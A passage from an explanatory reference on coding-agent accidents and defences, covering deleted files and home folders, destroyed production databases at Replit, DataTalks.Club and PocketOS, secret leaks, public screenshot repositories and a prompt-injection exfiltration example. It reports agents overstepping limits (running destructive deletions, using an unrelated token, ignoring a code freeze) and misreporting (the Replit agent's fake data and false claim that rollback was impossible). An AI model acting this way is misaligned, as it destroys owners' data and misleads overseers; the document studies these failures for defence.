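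An agent can also delete or overwrite the Git history, because `.git` is, as Zhong and colleagues point out, an ordinary folder. Rewriting the history with Git's tools can normally be undone at first, because the replaced commits stay in `.git` until a clean-up called garbage collection removes them. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the program that rewrote the history also ran garbage collection, so the old commits disappeared at once. The author's backup didn't help. Claude Code's session logs still contained the text of files it had written, edited or read, and the author used them to rebuild most of the files within a few hours, but not the history. This method works only until Claude Code deletes the logs.

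A copy on GitHub protects against much of this. If a command destroys `.git`, the developer can download the history again, up to the last push. Unpushed commits and anything that was never in Git are still lost. The remote copy needs branch protection against force pushes. A second copy on the same disk is much weaker protection, as a Windows developer found in September 2026.

### The 48,000 files

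The developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Most of the work went well. One remaining job was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project.

Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk.

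A script normally has to empty a folder before deleting it, so it goes into each subfolder and deletes the contents. When it reaches a junction, which is a link to another folder, it should remove the link without following it. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script instead followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to in the live project, but left the junctions in place.

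The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218 were live files. The script deleted the live files in 103 seconds, so a person watching would have had little chance to save them. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

The script also damaged `.git`, and SC Media UK reports that the file history was unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. A recent push would have limited the loss to newer work and files that Git didn't track.

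All of this comes from the developer's own account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is based on a Reddit post that had already disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale. The file count is also a poor measure of lost work, since project folders often contain thousands of downloaded packages and generated files that a developer can replace.

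Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Even a working sandbox might not have helped, because the agent normally needs write access to the live project.

### Deleted home folders

A user's home folder holds documents, settings and often all of their projects, so a command that deletes it can also delete every local Git repository and its history.

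In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol in a high-autonomy mode, had deleted most of the files in a Mac's home folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent that was reviewing the work ran `rm -rf` on the home folder during a clean-up. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the bin. Shumer stopped it before it reached the remaining files.

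The mistake involved `$HOME`, a shell variable that holds the location of the user's home folder. Developers sometimes set it to an empty temporary folder so that a program they are testing doesn't change their real settings. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, as explaining that in most of the cases OpenAI investigated, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME` for a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen if, for instance, the new value applied to only one command and the clean-up ran in a fresh shell, where `$HOME` had its original value.

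Sottiaux said these deletions mostly occurred when Codex had full access to the machine, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI promised extra safeguards and that two developers had files irreversibly deleted. OpenAI had patched the fault by 20 August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

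A single stray character can do the same damage. Willison (2025) quotes this command from another user's log:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are folders in a project, which Git could restore if someone had committed their contents. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the home folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a variant from November 2025, in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it tried to delete that folder, it left out the quotation marks around the name, so the shell substituted the home folder. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a report on Cursor's forum, also involves bad quoting. The agent blamed its own clean-up command, which was supposed to delete one build folder but emptied the user's desktop and bypassed the Recycle Bin.

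Sometimes the agent deletes far more than the user asked for. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project, and it deleted about 700 GB from the C: drive. The user noticed only when errors appeared for files that Codex lacked permission to delete. They had to repair Windows and then turned to recovery software as the only remaining option.

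Recovery software relies on a deleted file's contents staying on the disk until something overwrites them. The contents often don't last that long on a solid-state drive, which can erase the space soon after the operating system marks it as free. The CyberSec Guru describes a case in which recovery tools could still list the names of files that Claude Code had deleted, but the contents were all zeros.

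Nearly all of these losses began with an agent tidying up. Even testing a safeguard can destroy files, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script that would clear agents' temporary files without deleting anything still in use. During a test of the script, Claude deleted 700 GB of data, including a week's work.

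### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to make such commands reversible. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores files and finds them by name. YoloFS is an extra layer over the ordinary filesystem, and all of the agent's commands run on top of it. It therefore covers ignored files, files outside the project and `.git` itself. It works like this:

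1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS keeps the resulting changes in a separate store. When the command edits an existing file, YoloFS changes a copy. When the command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent sees the changes as if they were real, but the originals stay as they were.
2. YoloFS then takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, deleted or renamed.
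3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes on record, so the agent can return to them if going back was the mistake.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either accepts or discards them. The agent cannot do this itself.

When the user accepts the changes, YoloFS writes them to the real disk. The paper calls this a "commit", but it is unrelated to a Git commit. To make snapshots, YoloFS records each change in a running log and marks where in the log each command ended, so it doesn't copy the disk.

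The study ran Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one task, packaging the software also deletes its source code. In another, a program meant to check the code's style deletes two files. Some commands were readable scripts, while three were compiled programs whose source code the agent didn't have. The agent received no hint that anything might be wrong.

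With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. After the packaging command, for example, it saw that the source code, README and licence were missing. It went back to the previous snapshot, then traced the deletion through three levels of scripts. Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, found the problem and asked the user before going ahead.

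In the three tasks that the agent did not correct, it saw the changes and judged them acceptable. One script copied the code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. In another task, a setup script replaced the contents of `.env` and a settings file with defaults. YoloFS had not yet applied these changes to the real files, so the paper counts all 11 tasks as free of harm to those files. But in these three, preventing lasting harm would depend on a user rejecting changes that the agent had accepted. The tests used an automated program in place of a user, so they don't measure how often people would reject such changes.

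The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, to make unexpected effects easier for the agent to detect. A missing README is obvious in a project of that size. The same model would probably miss more in a large project, because a real build can create thousands of files and one harmful deletion would be harder to spot in the list.

The authors also checked whether YoloFS gets in the way of ordinary work. They used 112 routine tasks, each consisting of a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching for a file:

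| Setup | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code interrupted the user half as often, because changes that the user can reject later don't need approval first. Codex interrupted just as rarely without YoloFS, by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when a command had to run outside it. YoloFS also added little delay. In a trial on the Linux source code, it was as fast as the ordinary filesystem, except that accepting more than 100,000 files at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds.

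### What YoloFS cannot undo

Restoring a snapshot, like reverting a Git commit, can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS tries to stop the agent from reading it in the first place. If a command tries to open a private login key in the home folder, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, then refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time. But by default it doesn't ask about files inside the project, so an agent can read a `.env` file there unless the user sets a stricter rule.

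YoloFS also cannot undo changes on other computers, such as a push to GitHub or the deletion of a cloud server. A database on the developer's own laptop may be unprotected too. When an agent deletes records, a separate database server usually makes the change, and if that server was already running outside YoloFS, it writes straight to the disk.

### Commits, separate copies and backups

Developers already have simpler ways to limit the damage. The table compares them with YoloFS, assuming the developer pushes each commit to a protected branch and keeps backups where the agent can't reach them.

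| What is lost | Frequent commits | Separate working copy | Ordinary backup | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent edits to tracked files | Recovers them up to the last commit | Protects the user's edits if the agent stays in its own copy | Recovers them up to the last backup | Recovers them until the user accepts the changes |
| Ignored and untracked files | No help | Same protection as for edits | Recovers them up to the last backup | Recovers them until the user accepts the changes |
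| Files outside the project | No help | No help | Recovers them if the backup includes them | Recovers them until the user accepts the changes |
| The `.git` folder | Recovers the history up to the last push | Helps only if the copy has its own history | Recovers it up to the last backup | Recovers it until the user accepts the changes |
| A password's secrecy | No help | No help | No help | Can ask before the agent reads it |
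| Data on a remote system | No help | No help | Helps only if someone backs up that system | No help |

An agent can commit after every step with almost no overhead. A separate working copy gives the agent its own folder, so a careless `git reset --hard` there doesn't discard what the user is writing elsewhere. The copy can be a worktree, which shares the original's Git history, or a full clone, which has its own. Neither stops a shell command from reaching other folders on the disk. The Windows developer's mirror was also a separate copy, but its junctions led back to the original.

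Backups cover the most kinds of file, but if they run nightly, you can still lose a day's work. The agent may also be able to delete backups on an external drive that stays plugged in.

YoloFS is better at saving the last few hours of work, including uncommitted files, and it can reveal damage that the user would otherwise discover much later. But it currently runs only on Linux, while the 48,000 files were on a Windows machine and Shumer's were on a Mac. A recent push and a backup that the agent could not reach would have protected those two users best.

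## What happens when an agent can reach production?

A recent push and a separate backup protect the files on a developer's machine. Production data is harder to protect because customers depend on it and keep adding to it, so even last night's backup is out of date. In three well-documented incidents, a coding agent destroyed a live database during routine development work. Nobody had asked for the deletions, and none appeared in a pull request beforehand. All three owners eventually got their data back, two of them only with help from the company hosting it.

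### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded a community for people who run software companies called SaaStr, was building an app with Replit and posting about it every day. Replit's agent writes the app, and Replit also runs it and stores its data. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, the serious trouble began on 17 July, the eighth day, when Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports.

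Lemkin had told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and by SaaStr's count he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no setting that could enforce it. The agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,190 about companies.

Replit used the same database for development and for the live app, so the agent could reach production data with its ordinary access and didn't need to find a password first. Lemkin had assumed that each had its own database.

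The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback would reverse database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr calls the agent's statements an attempt at concealment, while Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. In its apology, the agent also said that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. Its explanation that it "panicked" is poor evidence of why it ran the commands, because the model generated that explanation afterwards.

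Masad promised separate development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr objected that a planning mode wouldn't enforce a freeze. Separating the databases matters more, because an agent that ignores its instructions can then destroy only test data. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database that opens as read-only in its database tool.

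### The wrong state file

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a set of text files. It lists the real servers and databases it manages in a state file. The command `terraform apply` makes the real resources match the text files, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file. Without a state file, Terraform acts as if no resources exist yet.

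Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, he describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate. Grigorev added it to the Terraform project that ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. It also meant that the agent was working with access to live systems. He had turned off Claude Code's permission checks, as he explained in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

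The accident took about an hour on the evening of 26 February:

1. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore began creating a second copy of everything. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it partway.
2. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop, including the real state file, and pointed Claude to the archive.
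3. Claude unpacked the archive. This replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude had trouble deleting some of the duplicates individually and proposed `terraform destroy`. Grigorev thought this was sensible and let it run.

The command deleted the live database, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. When Grigorev looked for the nightly snapshots, they had gone too. He upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

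Fortune (2026) attributes the incident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but production was in danger only after the correct state file arrived. If that file had stayed on the old laptop, `terraform destroy` would have deleted only the new copies.

Grigorev's two accounts also differ slightly. In the first, he says he "didn't stop" the agent from running the command. In the interview, he remembers agreeing with it and thinking, "Let's nuke it." In both, he could have refused but didn't, because he misunderstood what was on the list. He also says in the interview that AWS deletes the backups whenever anyone deletes a managed database. But in his earlier account, AWS support said the request had included an instruction to delete everything, so the loss of the backups may have depended on how Terraform made the request.

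### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident there in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

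The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production volumes. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately.

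On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was recovered 30 minutes after the two made contact. Counting from that contact makes Railway's response look faster than it does in Crane's earlier account. He said he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply, but 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

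Crane and Railway disagree about two of the missing barriers. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited authority. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but admitted that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. However, Crane's token was for managing domains, and if those were production domains, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production disk. He needed a limit on the kind of operation, and of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one designed for third-party apps offers that.

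The other disagreement is about backups. Crane said Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both. According to Abdelwahab, the request made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. A customer who can't see a backup or restore from it still has to wait for the hosting company.

Crane published the agent's explanation as a confession. In it, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" and admitted to breaking it. The rule mentions Git, not cloud storage, although its purpose was clear enough. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The request and the missing data are much firmer evidence than the agent's stated reasons.

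Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also have a 48-hour undo period. Railway also says that its built-in agent submits every destructive operation for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer reported asking that agent to analyse a connection error, and said it deleted the database's disk and created an empty one. Nobody has confirmed the report, and it may describe an older version.

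### Smaller projects and a silent bill

A July 2026 incident damaged a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), based on a Reddit post, reports that a developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the site's live database at Supabase, a database hosting company. The agent was allowed to run commands and repair the database's structure and content.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database changes, and ran its `prisma migrate diff` command. This command compares two versions of a database's structure and can use a "shadow" database to do so, a disposable copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the live database as the shadow. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated instructions that left out the tables for blog posts and access keys. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software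 tools. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame. Backups and other copies restored much of the data, but not all.

The AI Incident Database dates the event to 28 July and lists the Reddit user among those who deployed the agent. Its entry draws on the same Reddit post, so it isn't independent confirmation. The mechanism is plausible, and a person could easily miss it in an approval prompt because they might reasonably expect a command called "diff" to change nothing.

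*Critical Bug Report*, a similar complaint on Google's developer forum, describes an incident with the Antigravity coding tool running Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user with an app in testing asked for help with administrator access and then found the whole Supabase database empty. The agent said it had been trying to reset a password. The user had only a few active clients and began to re-enter the data by hand.

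Agents can also do harm by creating things, such as the overpriced Azure database behind the $2,400 bill in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection. Backups and deletion protection don't prevent this. If the agent had proposed the database in a tracked file, a reviewer would have seen its type but might not have known the price. A spending alert would probably have caught it in the first month.

### What agents do with vague instructions

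In several of these cases, the agent was mistaken about what it was changing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how often this happens when an instruction is unclear.

The study used 69 operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether they placed the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one. The files, tools and correct answer stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. The agents worked in isolated containers, with imitations of the larger cloud tools and without approval prompts. A program compared the environment before and after each run and recorded an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task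 required.

| Agent and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent refused, stopped at a plan or ended without doing anything useful. The agent overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The range in the paper's abstract is higher, at 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Neither range estimates everyday risk, because the researchers chose how many of the instructions would be vague.

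When the instruction named one exact target, the agent did only the right thing in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. This fell to 8.6% with the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" when several objects matched. Agents coped better when the action was vague than when the target was.

The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. They did more than the task required much more often on live systems, in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks, compared with at most 37.6% in any other category. A small change to traffic routing or alert settings can affect many services at once. The infrastructure figure is the least reliable because the category contains few tasks (seven in one part of the paper, three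 in another).

Two of the three models were small and cheap, and agents using newer models may ask the user more often instead of guessing. But PocketOS's agent was using a flagship model when it guessed. Ji and colleagues trace that deletion to an instruction that didn't enforce the limits of staging. More exact wording might have helped, but the agent was already working on a staging task and wrongly assumed that the volume belonged to staging, and an instruction can't correct every wrong assumption an agent makes about a system.

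### Is this only a permissions problem?

Many engineers would call these ordinary failures of least privilege, the long-standing principle that an account should have only the access its work requires. Amazon made this argument about its own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment in December 2025, interrupting an AWS service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that any tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region.

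This objection has considerable merit. People delete production databases too, and Ji and colleagues based one of their tasks on a deletion at GitLab in 2017. Railway's API handled the agent's request just as it would have handled one from a deployment script. After the Replit incident, the Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall told TechTarget that organisations should enforce the governance models professional developers already know. Without access to production, the agent could not have deleted the database, whatever it decided to do.

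The reply is that agents make old permission mistakes more dangerous. A developer fixing a staging problem probably wouldn't search unrelated files for a token and then use it to delete a disk. Crane's forgotten token may have been harmless while only people worked on that machine. Abdelwahab adds that people know why they are running a command, whereas an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift. He also argues that people stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. The Supabase agent, by contrast, stopped and reported the damage, but it had already emptied the tables.

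A person can delete a volume in seconds once they have decided to, but an agent can go from an error message to a deletion before anyone has read the error. That leaves little time for a colleague to object or for the developer to reconsider.

Grigorev accepts responsibility and doesn't blame Claude, while also saying that he wouldn't have unpacked the production state file and then run `terraform destroy` if he had been working by hand. Amazon's argument is right that the remedy is mostly to give agents less access. But if a team has had loose permissions for years without serious trouble, that isn't evidence that those permissions are safe for an agent.

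### Recording the risk before an accident

Salomon and colleagues propose a way to deal with loose permissions before they cause harm. Security teams already track flaws in software products under public identifiers called CVEs. A CVE usually applies to particular versions of a product, and updating the product fixes the flaw. But an agent can have too much access without any product being faulty, in which case there is nothing to update and possibly no record of the problem.

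Their August 2026 paper calls this situation an "agentic posture vulnerability". It has four conditions:

- The setup lasts beyond a single session.
- It applies to work that the team expects agents to do.
- The agent can cause a serious effect.
- That effect goes beyond what the task authorises, lacks a check that should come first, or leaves too little evidence for the team to trace it.

In one example, a team's agents deleted temporary production tables while debugging. Three developers had turned off approval prompts because the prompts slowed their work, and their machines held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on tables that a developer had created shortly before and meant to rebuild.

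A security team that looked only at the two commands would find them authorised and harmless and close the case, even though the agents could still delete an important table the next day. Under the proposal, the team would open one record for the agents' settings and credentials and give it an owner. It would close the record only after showing that agents could no longer delete production tables without a separate authorisation, or after someone had formally accepted the risk for a limited time. A new alert for `DROP TABLE` wouldn't be enough, because the next agent might cause damage with a different command.

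The paper doesn't claim to identify a new cause of failure, and a critic could fairly call its category another name for excess privilege. The useful part is the rule about when to close the record, which makes the team fix the access even when the last deletion did no harm. The evidence is thin, though. The paper gives one anonymous example, whose records are confidential, and doesn't test whether teams that adopt the method have fewer accidents. The authors' employer, Bluebear Security, may also benefit if customers start tracking a new category of problem.

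### Which measures would have worked?

The table applies five established measures to the four deletions with the fullest accounts. The judgements are this reference's own.

| Measure | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Supabase project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for development | Yes, with a separate database | Yes, if they reached only the new site | Yes, if no production token was on the machine | Yes, with a separate test database |
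| Read-only access by default | Yes | Yes, but the agent couldn't have built the new site either | Only if the domain token couldn't delete volumes | Yes |
| Deletion protection | Probably not, as it may not protect individual records | Yes for the database, until someone turned it off | Yes, if it covered the API | No, because Prisma emptied tables and didn't delete the database itself |
| Independent backups | Recovery only | Faster recovery | Recovery before Saturday's bookings | Fuller recovery |
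| Deployment only through a reviewed pipeline | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer read the list of deletions | Yes, if no other credential worked | Yes |

Separate credentials are the most reliable of these, because they work regardless of the agent's reasoning or the command it runs. The separation has to cover every credential the agent can find, not only the ones someone gave it. PocketOS could have configured its staging environment perfectly and still lost the database through the token in the other file.

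A reviewed pipeline has the same weakness, since an agent with production credentials can bypass it. The reviewer also has to be able to see what a command will do. Terraform can list what it is about to delete, so it is well suited to review. For the Supabase site, a reviewer would have needed to recognise the live database's address in a command that sounded harmless.

Deletion protection is easy to enable but limited. Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS after the accident, and notes that anyone with enough access can turn it off. It would at least have made the agent take a separate, suspicious-looking step. He also moved the state file to shared storage, so that it stays available when he switches laptops, and stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands.

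Backups don't prevent these deletions, but they limit the loss when the other measures fail. They need to survive the deletion of the original, and the owner needs to be able to restore them without help. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated job restores the latest AWS backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

He decided against separate AWS accounts for development and production. He told Rootly that he would use them if he had a team for each service, but that he works alone and didn't want the extra cost and upkeep. He also rejected a reviewed pipeline, since he would be approving his own changes.

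## How do secrets and data leave without a reviewable change?

When an agent deletes a production database, somebody usually notices within a day. A leak is harder to notice because it can leave every file and record unchanged.

### How a secret gets out

Imagine an agent working on the online shop's checkout, where a test can't connect to the payment company. The shop keeps its payment key in `.env`, next to the web address that the test should use. The key can become public in four ordinary steps:

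1. The agent opens `.env` to check the address.
2. The harness returns the whole file, so the key becomes part of the model's context, which is the text the model works from.
3. The harness sends this text to the model provider with each later request and saves a transcript on the developer's laptop.
4. The agent reports the fault on the payment company's public forum and pastes in a log that contains the key.

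The pull request shows only one corrected address. `.env` doesn't appear in it because Git ignores that file, and the agent didn't change it anyway. The transcript records what happened, but it may not look suspicious. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sends a file of cloud credentials to an attacker. Because the agent has the developer's own access, the log shows only a series of normal-looking tool calls.

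The third step happens whenever an agent reads a secret, even if nothing else goes wrong. In a small personal test, the blogger Kevin Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six projects and recorded everything that Codex and Claude Code sent to their providers. When the prompt asked for help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. Setup usually involves reading configuration files, so other tasks may expose less. A copy on the provider's servers is much less serious than a public post, but the secret is now in more places than its owner intended, including the transcript. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes how an attacker with access to a developer's machine can learn from saved sessions what the user asked for and where the projects are.

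Moving the key from `.env` to an environment variable still leaves it exposed. An environment variable is a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the shell commands that Claude Code runs inherit any secret in its environment, even when they run in a sandbox. So do hooks and local connectors. A script can therefore read the key and send it elsewhere without the key appearing in the model's context or the transcript.

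### What a secret scanner can find

Many teams use a secret scanner, a program that searches commits for text that looks like a password or key. GitGuardian, which sells such a scanner, counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. A secret appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for that gap. People who use Claude Code may, for instance, work on more projects that need keys for AI services.

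Agents have also created new places for secrets to end up in a repository. When a user permanently approves a command in Claude Code, the tool saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file inside the project. A post on ironPeak describes database passwords and other keys that ended up in Git history this way. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these local settings files on public GitHub, and another 1,160 in Git history, shared settings and stored chat transcripts. People also expose secrets by hand. Radware's *The New .env* found hundreds of public projects where developers had left a working key in the instructions they wrote for their agent.

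A scanner has a fair chance with all of these because the secret is text in a commit. It has little chance with the rest of the path:

| Where the secret ends up | Would a scan of commits find it? |
|---|---|
| Command output or the model's context | No. This text doesn't enter the repository. |
| The transcript on the laptop | Only if somebody commits the transcript. |
| The agent's settings or instructions | Usually, if somebody commits the file and the secret has a recognisable form. |
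| A screenshot in a public repository | Probably not. The secret is in an image, and the company may not know about the repository. |
| A public post or a request to another server | No. |

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about output that nobody saves in a scannable form. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) adds that existing detectors don't cover credentials that scripts print into the model's context.

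Even when a scanner finds a secret, it often does so after the push, when reverting the commit is no longer enough. The team has to rotate the credential by issuing a new one and cancelling the old one. Rotation doesn't undo anything a thief has already done, and the team has to know which credentials were exposed. If an agent printed every environment variable, the cautious assumption is that every credential stored in them was exposed.

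A company can rotate a leaked database password in minutes, but it has no equivalent fix for other kinds of leaked data, such as customers' billing histories.

### Leaks without an attacker

In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that an assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the computer, and production passwords and HR tokens leaked. The assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files across ten sessions, despite earlier warnings.

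The assistant's admission is weak evidence of why it did this, for the same reason as the Replit agent's apology. TechRadar also tags the story with a product from NordLayer, a security company with an interest in such cases. The behaviour is still plausible, because reading a whole file is the simplest way to look up one setting, and a warning given in one session doesn't carry over to the next unless somebody saves it. Even a saved warning may not help much, since the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a written instruction not to read secrets as a preference, not enforcement. A small command that returned only the requested setting would have exposed far less.

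On 29 September 2026, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that it had found more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. Typically, a developer had asked an agent to change how a screen looked and to show reviewers the result. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request in a browser, but the agents worked from the command line and couldn't use that feature. Some created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

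At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial company, they showed a withdrawal screen for a named client. The practice could also spread. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as reusable instructions within a week. They went on to publish more than 1,000 screen images and videos, including some of features that the company wasn't due to release for weeks or months.

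Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, using a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted that images stored in the private repository wouldn't display for reviewers. To display them without leaving extra files in that repository, it created a public one. Both aims were sensible, but the public repository made the images visible to everyone, when only two or three colleagues needed to see them.

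Code review didn't stop this leak, even though it happened during review. The screenshots were already public by the time a reviewer saw them, and they would have looked like normal attachments. The companies' security teams had little chance of noticing either, because in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username.

Glow's figures probably include some human decisions. About a third of the organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review, and some of those developers may have chosen it themselves. At several large organisations, though, the agent found the tool on its own.

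CybelAngel's *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub* describes a simpler case, in which a consultant's coding tool uploaded confidential client notes during normal use, again without anyone having tricked it.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can cause the same kind of leak on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

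- The agent can reach private data, such as source code or credentials.
- It reads untrusted content, such as a stranger's bug report.
- It can communicate with the outside world.

The attacker injects instructions telling the agent to collect the private data and send it out. Willison gives an example from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. A web page posing as a request for debugging help could trick OpenHands, a coding agent, into searching its environment variables for GitHub tokens and sending them to an outside server.

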